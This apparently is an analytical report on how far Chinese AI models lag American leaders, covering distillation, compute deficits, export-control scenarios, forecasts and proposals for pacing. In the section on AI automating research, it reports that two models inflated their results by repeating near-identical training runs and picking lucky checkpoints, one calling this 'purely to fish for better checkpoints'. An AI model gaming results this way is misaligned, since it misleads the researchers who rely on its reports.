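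In practice, the effect of distillation is hard to separate from early gains that take little compute, because distillation can further reduce the compute a new method needs. Microsoft first trained Phi-4-reasoning on answers from OpenAI's o3-mini and then needed less than 10^20 FLOP of RL, under a thousandth of what R1 took. Nvidia trained a reasoning model on R1's answers and used about as much compute for RL as DeepSeek had, but this was less than 1% of the compute used to train the Nvidia model's own base model. Both models did well on benchmarks. A new method may therefore bring followers closer partly because it gives them a new kind of answer to imitate.

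scaling01 suggests a way to detect distillation. American companies block many requests about hacking and weapons, so models that depend on distillation should be weak in those fields. GLM-5.2's result in the simulated cyberattacks seemed to support this, but GLM-5.3's much better result in September counts against it.

The choice of benchmarks could also create the pattern, because RL works best on tasks whose results a program can check, and many popular benchmarks consist of such tasks. R1's weakness on factual questions and K3's in advanced mathematics both fit this explanation. The explanation is compatible with early gains taking little compute, but it would mean that the lag in general ability shrinks less than the headlines suggest.

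Luck may have played a part too. DeepSeek finished a strong base model just as the new method became public, and a few months' delay would have made R1 look much less impressive. OpenAI had announced the stronger o3 a month before R1 came out. scaling01 points out that the apparent catching up in 2026 is based on few models and on the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may simply have made lucky bets.

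The claim therefore rests on one clear case and one doubtful one. By contrast, even a first attempt at a model the size of GPT-3 was expensive, and others took one to two years to match it. This suggests that a new method brings followers closer only if it is cheap to try. The next method, which might be using AI systems to do AI research, could favour the leaders from the start if it is expensive.

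## Does a smaller compute budget also slow research?

A smaller compute budget probably slows research, because developers need compute to test new ideas. With a tenth of the leader's compute, a follower might make its own discoveries about half as fast. This adds only about two months to the lag as long as methods keep spreading between developers, but if that stopped, the lag would grow every year. AI systems that do AI research could make the effect much larger, since a leader can run more copies of a better model.

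### Where research compute goes

OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai spent most of their research and development (R&D) compute on things other than final training runs, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). The figures for OpenAI are for 2024. Those for MiniMax and Z.ai cover twelve months in 2024 and 2025, and come from documents the companies published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

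| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments, machine-written training data and models that the companies never released. OpenAI had about 24 times as much compute for this as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are both small, so these ratios are well above the typical Chinese deficit of about tenfold.

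MiniMax's share might be higher because it skips experiments by copying what works elsewhere, or because it trains video models. One video model, Hailuo 02, used about 40% of MiniMax's final-run compute. Without the video models the share is about 12%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes research on video.

### How slower research affects the lag

In a simple model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power α. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute then makes its own discoveries at R^(−α) times the leader's speed. With α = 0.3 and R = 10, that is 10^(−0.3) ≈ 0.50, or about half the leader's speed.

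If methods never spread, the follower's efficiency falls further behind each year. For example, if each year the leader's efficiency triples and compute grows fivefold for both, the follower's efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year and its lag grows by 2.4 months a year.

Copying stops this growth. In Nelson and Phelps's model of diffusion, a follower closes a share φ of the gap in technology each year. Adding the follower's own research, at a fraction s of the leader's speed, changes the steady gap to:

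T/A = 1 + (1 − s)g/φ

Here T is the leader's efficiency, A is the follower's and g is the leader's growth rate. With φ = 1, g = 1.1 and s = 0.5, the leader is 1.55 times as efficient as the follower. Combined with a tenfold compute deficit, this gives a lag of (ln 10 + ln 1.55) / ln 15 = 1.01 years, or about 12 months.

| α | Follower's research speed | Yearly growth of the lag without copying | Steady lag with copying |
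|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none | 10.2 months |
| 0.1 | 79% | 1.0 months | 11.1 months |
| 0.3 | 50% | 2.4 months | 12.1 months |
| 0.5 | 32% | 3.3 months | 12.7 months |
| 1 | 10% | 4.4 months | 13.2 months |

The value of α therefore greatly affects the lag of a follower that has to work alone, but it changes the lag of one that can copy by at most three months. The last column assumes that the follower's own discoveries differ from the ones it copies. If they only duplicate the leader's, the follower's lag is about 13.5 months for any value of α.

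### Can researchers replace compute?

There is no good direct estimate of α. It depends on how far a developer can make up for missing experiments with more or better researchers, who might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a formula that economists often use for two inputs:

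F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either holds research back. The table gives research effort relative to a leader with K = L = 1, assuming both inputs have equal weight.

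| σ | Effort with a tenth of the compute | Researchers needed to make up for it | Effort with full compute and 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | no number is enough | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 10 times as many | 10 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 2.8 times as many | 30 |

When σ = 1, α equals γλ, where λ is below 1 if extra effort brings less than proportional progress. Equal weights (γ = 0.5) and λ = 0.6 would give the α of 0.3 used above.

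Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers should be good substitutes. Their first estimate of σ, based on this reasoning, was 2.58. But experiments also have to grow as models grow, so a second version used the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. That estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers cannot replace experiments at all.

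Neither estimate deserves much weight. Both use only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, which means the number of full-size experiments never changed. They concede that this assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

Even if σ were zero, a follower would not necessarily make discoveries more slowly. If it has a tenth of the leader's research compute and its models take a tenth of the compute to train, it can run as many experiments at the full size of its own models as the leader can at the full size of the leader's. It would be at a disadvantage in testing methods at the leader's scale, which matters for methods whose benefits grow with scale.

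### What past discoveries needed

Many important methods took little compute to discover. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, and adds up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported. The Transformer experiments used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

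Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under strict compute limits. About half would still have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Barnett concludes that US export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation of this kind will need 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s by 2028. DeepSeek's estimated stock of 35,000 B300-equivalents could supply that 10^24 FLOP in about eight hours.

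So a tenfold deficit rarely prevents a developer from making any single discovery, but it limits how many ideas the developer can test at once. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later tests of whether a method works at scale, which may account for much of the compute that companies use for research. They also leave out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed developers. The conclusion about export controls is too strong, because the evidence shows that followers can still invent but doesn't show that they can do so as fast as the leaders.

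### Efficiency born of scarcity

Scarcity may also push researchers towards methods that save compute. Barnett accepts that developers under tight limits would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for different kinds of innovation.

DeepSeek's memory-saving designs are the usual example. While a language model writes, it keeps the results of earlier attention calculations in a cache to avoid repeating them. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up scarce memory on the chips. *The AI Race Just Got Awkward*, an anonymous blog post (insufferable.dev, 2026), gives the cache size for a million tokens as 389 gigabytes in DeepSeek's first model, 48 in V3.2 and 0.89 in V4.1-Flash, a 437-fold reduction overall. DeepSeek shrank the cache by compressing the stored results, sharing them between the model's layers and storing them at lower precision. The same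 savings reduce the computing resources needed for practice attempts in reinforcement learning.

The leaders could use these designs as soon as DeepSeek published them. insufferable.dev argues that they did, citing price cuts for rereading cached text of 60% at Anthropic and 80% at OpenAI between July and September 2026. Prices alone are weak evidence, since competition or cheaper chips could also have lowered them. But both companies cut the price of cached text by more than the price of new input, which suggests they had found a way to save memory, whether DeepSeek's or their own.

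Savings that both sides share leave R unchanged, so DeepSeek's designs give it an advantage only until others copy them. In *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) writes that American developers have already absorbed Chinese efficiency gains, and that some models from OpenAI and Google now compete on cost as well as ability.

It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's inventiveness comes from scarcity. American companies spend billions on serving users, so they have reason to save memory too. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed five, though Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own work, which could inflate that count. Five is an impressive share for one company, but most of the methods came from elsewhere. Scarcity has plausibly changed what Chinese developers work on without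 making up for the experiments they lack the compute to run.

### How much AI speeds up research

AI systems now do part of the research, so compute can provide labour as well as run experiments. The best evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed employees and examined internal data.

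Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

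The estimate depends heavily on the method used. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, and other choices of method give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. The company said it did this because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", which implies that followers could use it.

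If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, methods would have to improve 2.7 to 3.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that σ is 1. Under these assumptions, labour must become nine times as productive to make research three times as fast with the same experiments. Cotra raises this to about ten because each further discovery takes more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

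METR's result is also evidence about whether compute is a bottleneck. When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can more than double research effort (see the table above), so a threefold acceleration due to AI would rule out labour and compute being such strong complements. But if overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, methods need to improve at most twice as fast, which is just possible when σ is 0.5.

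The companies' own measurements mostly count activity. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its software, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. OpenAI's research teams run 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than such figures because research has many other bottlenecks.

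AI does much worse when it has to invent something by itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 chip-hours each to devise a new post-training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

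Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in their training data but did not match it.

These results do not contradict METR's, because people at Anthropic still choose the direction of research and judge the results. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. AI assistants that write code, run experiments and find faults can help a company work much faster, even if the assistants have no important ideas of their own. However, the test covers one invention and uses little compute, so it is weak evidence of what thousands of agents could do with a leader's full budget.

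### A decisive lead or a few more months?

Some analysts expect faster research to speed up later research. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" once AI helps to build better AI. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees no clear bottleneck, though METR's analysis of bottlenecks was redacted.

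Others expect a more gradual effect. In September, before METR's report, Denain told Lambert (2026) in *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* that the companies' published measurements were not strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists human labour, experiments and training compute among the things that could run short and weaken the feedback.

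Much of this disagreement is about the value of σ. If labour and compute are substitutes, AI workers can keep speeding up research with a fixed stock of chips, as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If they are strong complements, the extra workers wait for experiments. In that case, the leader would keep its advantage in experiments, but its research would not pull further and further ahead of everyone else's.

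Whether the leader's new methods spread matters just as much for the lag. Suppose R stays at 10, methods take six months to spread and the leader's overall pace of progress suddenly doubles because of better methods. If the new methods spread as before, the follower soon speeds up too. Suppose instead that they stay secret and the follower's methods keep improving threefold a year. The table gives the backward-looking lag and, in brackets, the same gap in months of progress at the leader's old pace.

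| Time since the leader sped up | New methods spread in six months | New methods stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 12.6 (12.6) | 12.6 (12.6) |
| 1 year | 9.3 (18.6) | 12.6 (24.6) |
| 2 years | 9.3 (18.6) | 18.3 (36.6) |
| 3 years | 9.3 (18.6) | 24.3 (48.6) |

If methods spread, the lag shrinks by three months, although the gap in capability grows by half. If methods stay secret, the lag stays the same for the first year, because the follower is still passing capability levels that the leader reached before the leader sped up. The lag then grows by six months a year. A stable lag can therefore still leave the leader decisively ahead if capability advances enough in those months.

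The evidence so far fits better with methods spreading to followers than with methods staying secret. A follower seven months behind in October 2025, when Anthropic's progress sped up, would have reached the leader's October level in May 2026. If the leader's methods had stayed secret, the follower's lag should have grown from then on, but by July the measured lag had shrunk to between four and five months. This comparison covers only two months, and distillation may have helped the followers.

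Chinese developers also have AI agents. Kimi K3 came closest to the leaders in coding and agent work, the skills that speed up research most directly. The larger handicap may be the number of agents they can run. China's compute deficit is a factor of about 6.2 when measured by memory bandwidth, which matters most for running models. If OpenAI has enough compute for 3.1 days of agent work per human working day, a follower with the same number of researchers and that deficit would have enough for only half a day. It could run more by taking chips from experiments or users.

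In April, Epoch AI judged that such gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive. It expected that to change within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even at a constant R. 祁 fears that a steady time lag will turn into a lasting difference in speed as American companies restrict distillation and keep their best models for their own research. On version 5.0.2 of the Artificial Analysis index, 祁 puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, an 18-point gap, compared with the 11 or 12 points that EconoTimes reported. The harder tests introduced in October explain part of the gap, and 祁 accepts that there is not yet enough evidence of a lasting speed difference.

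## What lag do forecasts expect under export controls?

Strictly enforced export controls would probably put Chinese developers about nine months behind the leaders in 2027, compared with six months under looser controls. By 2030 the lag could be from two to ten months, depending as much on how many chips China can make as on what the United States does. Anthropic expects a lag of one to two years if the US government acts against both chip leaks and distillation.

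### Two paths for the compute deficit

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all compute available to Chinese firms. In its first scenario, President Trump takes a "transactional" approach to China, and Chinese companies can keep renting American chips, but only through the large American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production.

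In the second scenario, the government strictly enforces its limits on smuggling and renting and withdraws the licences for the H200. R doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it rises to 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows fast.

American policy matters most if Chinese chipmakers do badly, when R in 2030 is 17 under strict controls and 5 under loose ones. If they do well, R is 5 under strict controls and 3 under loose ones. R could therefore be 5 either because controls are loose and Chinese chipmakers disappoint, or because controls are strict and the chipmakers succeed.

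Rhodium Group thinks the outcome will most likely fall somewhere between the two scenarios, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the shifting influence of technology executives in the White House will keep the government from committing to either. Enforcement can stall, as in the case of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation over missing chips. Rhodium Group cites reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. The department added Megaspeed to its export blacklist only in late November 2026, after press leaks exposed the case.

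### The lag at each ratio

Rhodium Group forecasts compute but does not convert it into months of lag. The lags in the table are calculated from its ratios and the formulas in earlier sections, so they are not a published forecast.

| Scenario | R | Basic formula | With delay and distillation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | 9 months | 6 months | 3 to 12 |
| Transactional, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 5 | 7 months | 5 months | 2 to 10 |
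| Transactional, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 3 | 5 months | 2 months | 0 to 7 |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | 11 months | 9 months | 4 to 15 |
| Strict, 2030, slow Chinese chip growth | 17 | 13 months | 10 months | 6 to 17 |
| Strict, 2030, fast Chinese chip growth | 5 | 7 months | 5 months | 2 to 10 |

The basic formula assumes compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold. The next column adds a six-month diffusion delay and a threefold saving from distillation. The short end of the range comes from assuming tenfold efficiency gains, a three-month delay and a fivefold saving. The long end comes from assuming compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency threefold, with an eight-month delay and a twofold saving.

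The estimates that include delay and distillation match the current lag fairly well. An R of 6 gives a lag of five and a half months, and Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI. The ranges are wide because each end combines several assumptions that all raise the lag or all lower it, so the true lag is probably well inside them. The lag of zero is unrealistic because distillation takes time.

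The differences between scenarios are more reliable than the lags themselves, because the delay and the distillation saving cancel out if they are the same in both scenarios. Doubling the compute ratio R adds three months to the lag at the usual growth rates, two months if efficiency improves tenfold a year, and four if compute grows only 2.6-fold a year. National ratios may understate the deficit between the leading companies, whose ratio was about 10 when the national figure was 8.1. Using the companies' ratio would add about a month to each lag.

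The backward-looking lag would respond slowly, because a developer's best model does not get worse when the developer loses chips. If R doubled overnight, the extra three months of lag would take at least three months to appear, and probably longer, because Chinese companies would still be releasing models they had trained before the change.

### Published forecasts of the lag

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and disrupts distillation. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing, and China does not match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

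The lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible. Without distillation and with a six-month diffusion delay, an R of 12 gives a lag of 13 months, and an R of 17 gives 15 months. But at the same growth rates, a lag of 24 months would need an R of about 130, far above anything in Rhodium Group's scenarios, so something besides chips would have to slow the followers down. Anthropic argues that a compute advantage compounds, because more experiments lead to better algorithms and AI systems will increasingly do the research. For that to produce a two-year lag, the leaders would have to keep their methods secret, and so far methods have kept spreading.

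Other forecasts are less dramatic. In November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed 2026) forecast a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and the crackdown on distillation. That matches the estimate for an R of 12. But it would hardly be a change if Dan Wang is right in Freedom Frequency that the lag is already six to nine months.

Epoch AI gives no figure for the lag. In April 2026 it judged that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, because of the export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. It also saw reasons the gap might grow. American companies are building data centres with millions of chips, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may be widening. Epoch AI is much less certain about the longer term, which depends on future export rules, chip smuggling and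 rental, and how hard China tries to catch up.

scaling01 extended past trends instead of reasoning from compute. In July 2026 the trend line for Chinese models reached Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch. The 90% band ran from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. The lines for the two fastest-improving companies got there sooner, on 23 December for Moonshot and 31 December for Z.ai.

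If these ECI trends continue, Chinese models never catch up with the leaders. But the same method applied to the Artificial Analysis index shows Chinese models overtaking the leaders in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. scaling01 trusts the ECI more, but because the method gives opposite results on the two indices, it is a poor guide to anything more than a few months away.

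### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

A Chinese model has probably matched Mythos Preview in general ability, months earlier than projected. In *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion thread, a commenter cites Epoch AI's ECI score of 162 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released that model on 23 October 2026, six and a half months after Mythos Preview's launch. The release came more than four months before scaling01's central forecast date for China and two weeks before the start of the 90% interval for Moonshot alone.

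The one-point margin means little by itself. scaling01 converted Mythos Preview's score from Anthropic's own index, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, and Epoch AI's refits have changed at least one other model's score by almost two points. But if Mythos Preview's true score were 163, Moonshot would reach it in only about another month at its usual pace, so the projection for China would still have been too slow. Part of the error came from the starting point, because scaling01's early score for Kimi K3 was more than a point below the centre of Epoch AI's interval.

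The answer is less clear for hacking, the ability that drew the most attention to Mythos Preview. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) before publishing its weights. In Anthropic's hacking test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview but did not match it.

K3.1 Pro's score also puts it six months behind on the ECI. According to the same LessWrong comment, the first model to score above 162 was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, exactly six months before K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind in July by this measure, so the lag grew by about a month and a half. On the Progress Index, the lag shrank by a month between the same two models, which is another reason to doubt that there has been any clear trend since July.

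### How earlier forecasts have done

In May 2025 Heim predicted for RAND that China would probably match American models that year, but it did not. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has been American, and by December 2025 the best Chinese model was seven and a half months behind.

Heim also expected export controls to "bite harder" as training moved to clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Replacing 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more energy and be harder to run as one system. The lag shrank in the first half of 2026, so it does not yet support this prediction. But Heim's main argument was that a country with ten times another's compute can run about ten times as many AI "employees", even if their best models are equally good.

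CNAS said in July 2025 that the gap should widen if technical trends held and the controls increasingly hindered China. The gap widened in the second half of 2025, then narrowed until July 2026. CNAS didn't say how much it would widen or by when, so almost no short-term result could prove the prediction wrong.

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, was closer. It put Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026, and Kimi K3's actual lag that July was four to six months, depending on the method. In the scenario, China gets within about two months only later, after stealing an American model. Abu Baker first criticised the scenario for putting Chinese models one to three months behind, but a commenter pointed out the mid-2026 figure.

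So far, predictions that China would catch up and predictions that its lag would steadily grow have both been less accurate than a guess that the lag would stay at around six months.

### Do controls lengthen the lag?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other critics of export controls argue that tighter rules push China to develop its own chips faster and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American ones. Anthropic replies that China's main chip programmes began years before the controls and have not solved the industry's problems. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese chipmakers still lack the most advanced machines for printing circuits and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory.

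Anthropic's reply shows that China wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have added to the effort by leaving Huawei with customers who would have preferred Nvidia. The Chinese government also sends customers to Huawei when it restricts American imports. Rhodium Group expects the government to keep pursuing self-reliance even if American policy remains muddled, which suggests that looser controls would do little to slow China's chipmakers.

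Suppose the objection were right, and strict controls were the whole reason for fast growth in Chinese chip production. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, R would then be 5 in 2030 under either strict controls with fast growth or loose controls with slow growth. Strict controls would not change the lag in 2030, but they would make it two or three months longer in 2027. The objection is more serious for the years after 2030, because a larger Chinese chip industry would keep growing. People who expect AI systems to start building their own successors before 2030 will care more about the earlier advantage.

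There is better evidence that leaks weaken the controls. Nanos and colleagues traced restricted Nvidia chips to China, and RAND describes an even larger failure in chipmaking. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's computing, for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company, enough for about a million H100-equivalents. That is slightly more than all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count. If many of the chips in that count contain TSMC's dies, China's own factories have produced much less than it suggests, which makes slow growth more likely. After news of the December 2024 restrictions leaked that July, Chinese firms also stockpiled enough high-bandwidth memory to last several years.

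Tighter controls on chips may also make followers rely more on distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). It found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs as access to chips tightened. If the saving from distillation, M, rose from 3 to 6, it would cancel the effect of doubling R.

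Ending distillation would add about five months to the lag, compared with three for doubling the compute deficit. Anthropic argues that chip controls could also limit distillation, because it takes some compute. That effect is probably small, since the training takes so little.

Leaks weaken the controls but do not make them useless. Smuggled chips cost more, and a follower that has to smuggle or rent chips will usually have fewer than one that can buy them freely. A Chinese cloud executive quoted by Anthropic called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge".

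### If the leaders slow down on purpose

All these forecasts assume that the leaders keep advancing as fast as they can. In 2026 Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing", which Parrack defines as deliberately running research on the most capable AI below its maximum speed while still offering AI to users. Pacing is meant to leave more time for safety work.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a decision about pacing should depend on how large the gap would be if the leaders slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into two parts. The home-grown part comes from China's own compute, talent and data. The part derived from the United States comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased practice tasks for RL, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They consider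 distillation especially important because it may contribute a lot and be relatively easy to stop.

A slowdown would not stop smuggled chips from arriving, but followers would eventually run out of new methods to copy and stronger models to distil. Their rate of progress would then depend on what they can do without the leaders.

Suppose a follower is seven months behind a leader whose compute grows fivefold and whose efficiency grows threefold each year. The follower's effective compute is about a fifth of the leader's. If the leader stops, how long the follower takes to catch up depends only on its own growth.

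| Follower's compute growth per year | Follower's efficiency growth per year | Time to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | Threefold | 7 months |
| Fivefold | 1.7-fold | 9 months |
| Twofold | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
| None | 1.7-fold | 35 months |

The 1.7-fold rate is for a follower that does research half as fast as the leader did and has nothing left to copy. In every row, the follower starts seven months behind, so the present lag can't be used to tell which row applies. The lag would also become misleading. In the second row, the follower reaches the leader's level nine months after the leader did, so its lag has grown from seven months to nine even though the two are now equally capable.

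Export controls would matter more in this situation than in an ordinary race. Cutting the follower's compute growth from fivefold to twofold a year gives the leader more than six extra months. This supports the argument, which Rhodium Group attributes to Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls, that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too.

The table leaves out some effects of copying. If methods take six months to diffuse, those the leader had already developed would keep reaching the follower for that long, so at first the follower might advance almost as fast as before. Overtaking the leader would be harder than catching up, because the follower cannot easily use the leader's outputs to train abilities that the leader's model lacks. If distillation had been saving the follower a factor of three, the follower would have to replace that saving with its own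 compute and methods before going further. At the growth rates in the second row, this would take about six more months.

If the lag is around six months, a short pause seems to carry little risk of losing the lead. Abu Baker suggests that the leading American companies could slow down for about a month without coordinating with China. A year-long pause could lose the lead if Chinese developers made enough progress on their own.

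Some advocates of pacing expect it to slow China as well. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and weaker methods and models to steal. *America First* makes a similar argument about open-weight models outside the United States but calls it speculation. The paper also says that American companies could delay making new abilities public without slowing their internal progress as much, which would help them keep their lead.

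Leaders could also slow down without stopping. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping research on more capable AI at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027. The company in its example currently spends 64%. The paper roughly estimates that the cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of AI improving itself, by a year. If a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute spent 64% of it on this research, the capped leader would still have more than twice the follower's research compute.

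Parrack likewise thinks the United States can slow down without falling behind. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast. The company could give up some of that speed for safety work.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. By Pilz and Khan's figures, the top five Chinese developers together have about 650,000 B300-equivalents, nearly half as many as the average American leader. If they pooled these chips and used 64% of them for research, they would have about twice the research compute of an average American leader under the 15% cap. The cap would then have to be looser, or American companies would have to pool their research too.

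Theft could also wipe out the lead, however fast research moves. Parrack warns that a lead is illusory if China can copy models or secret methods overnight, and that the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. A slowdown would protect the lead only if the companies used the extra time to improve their security.
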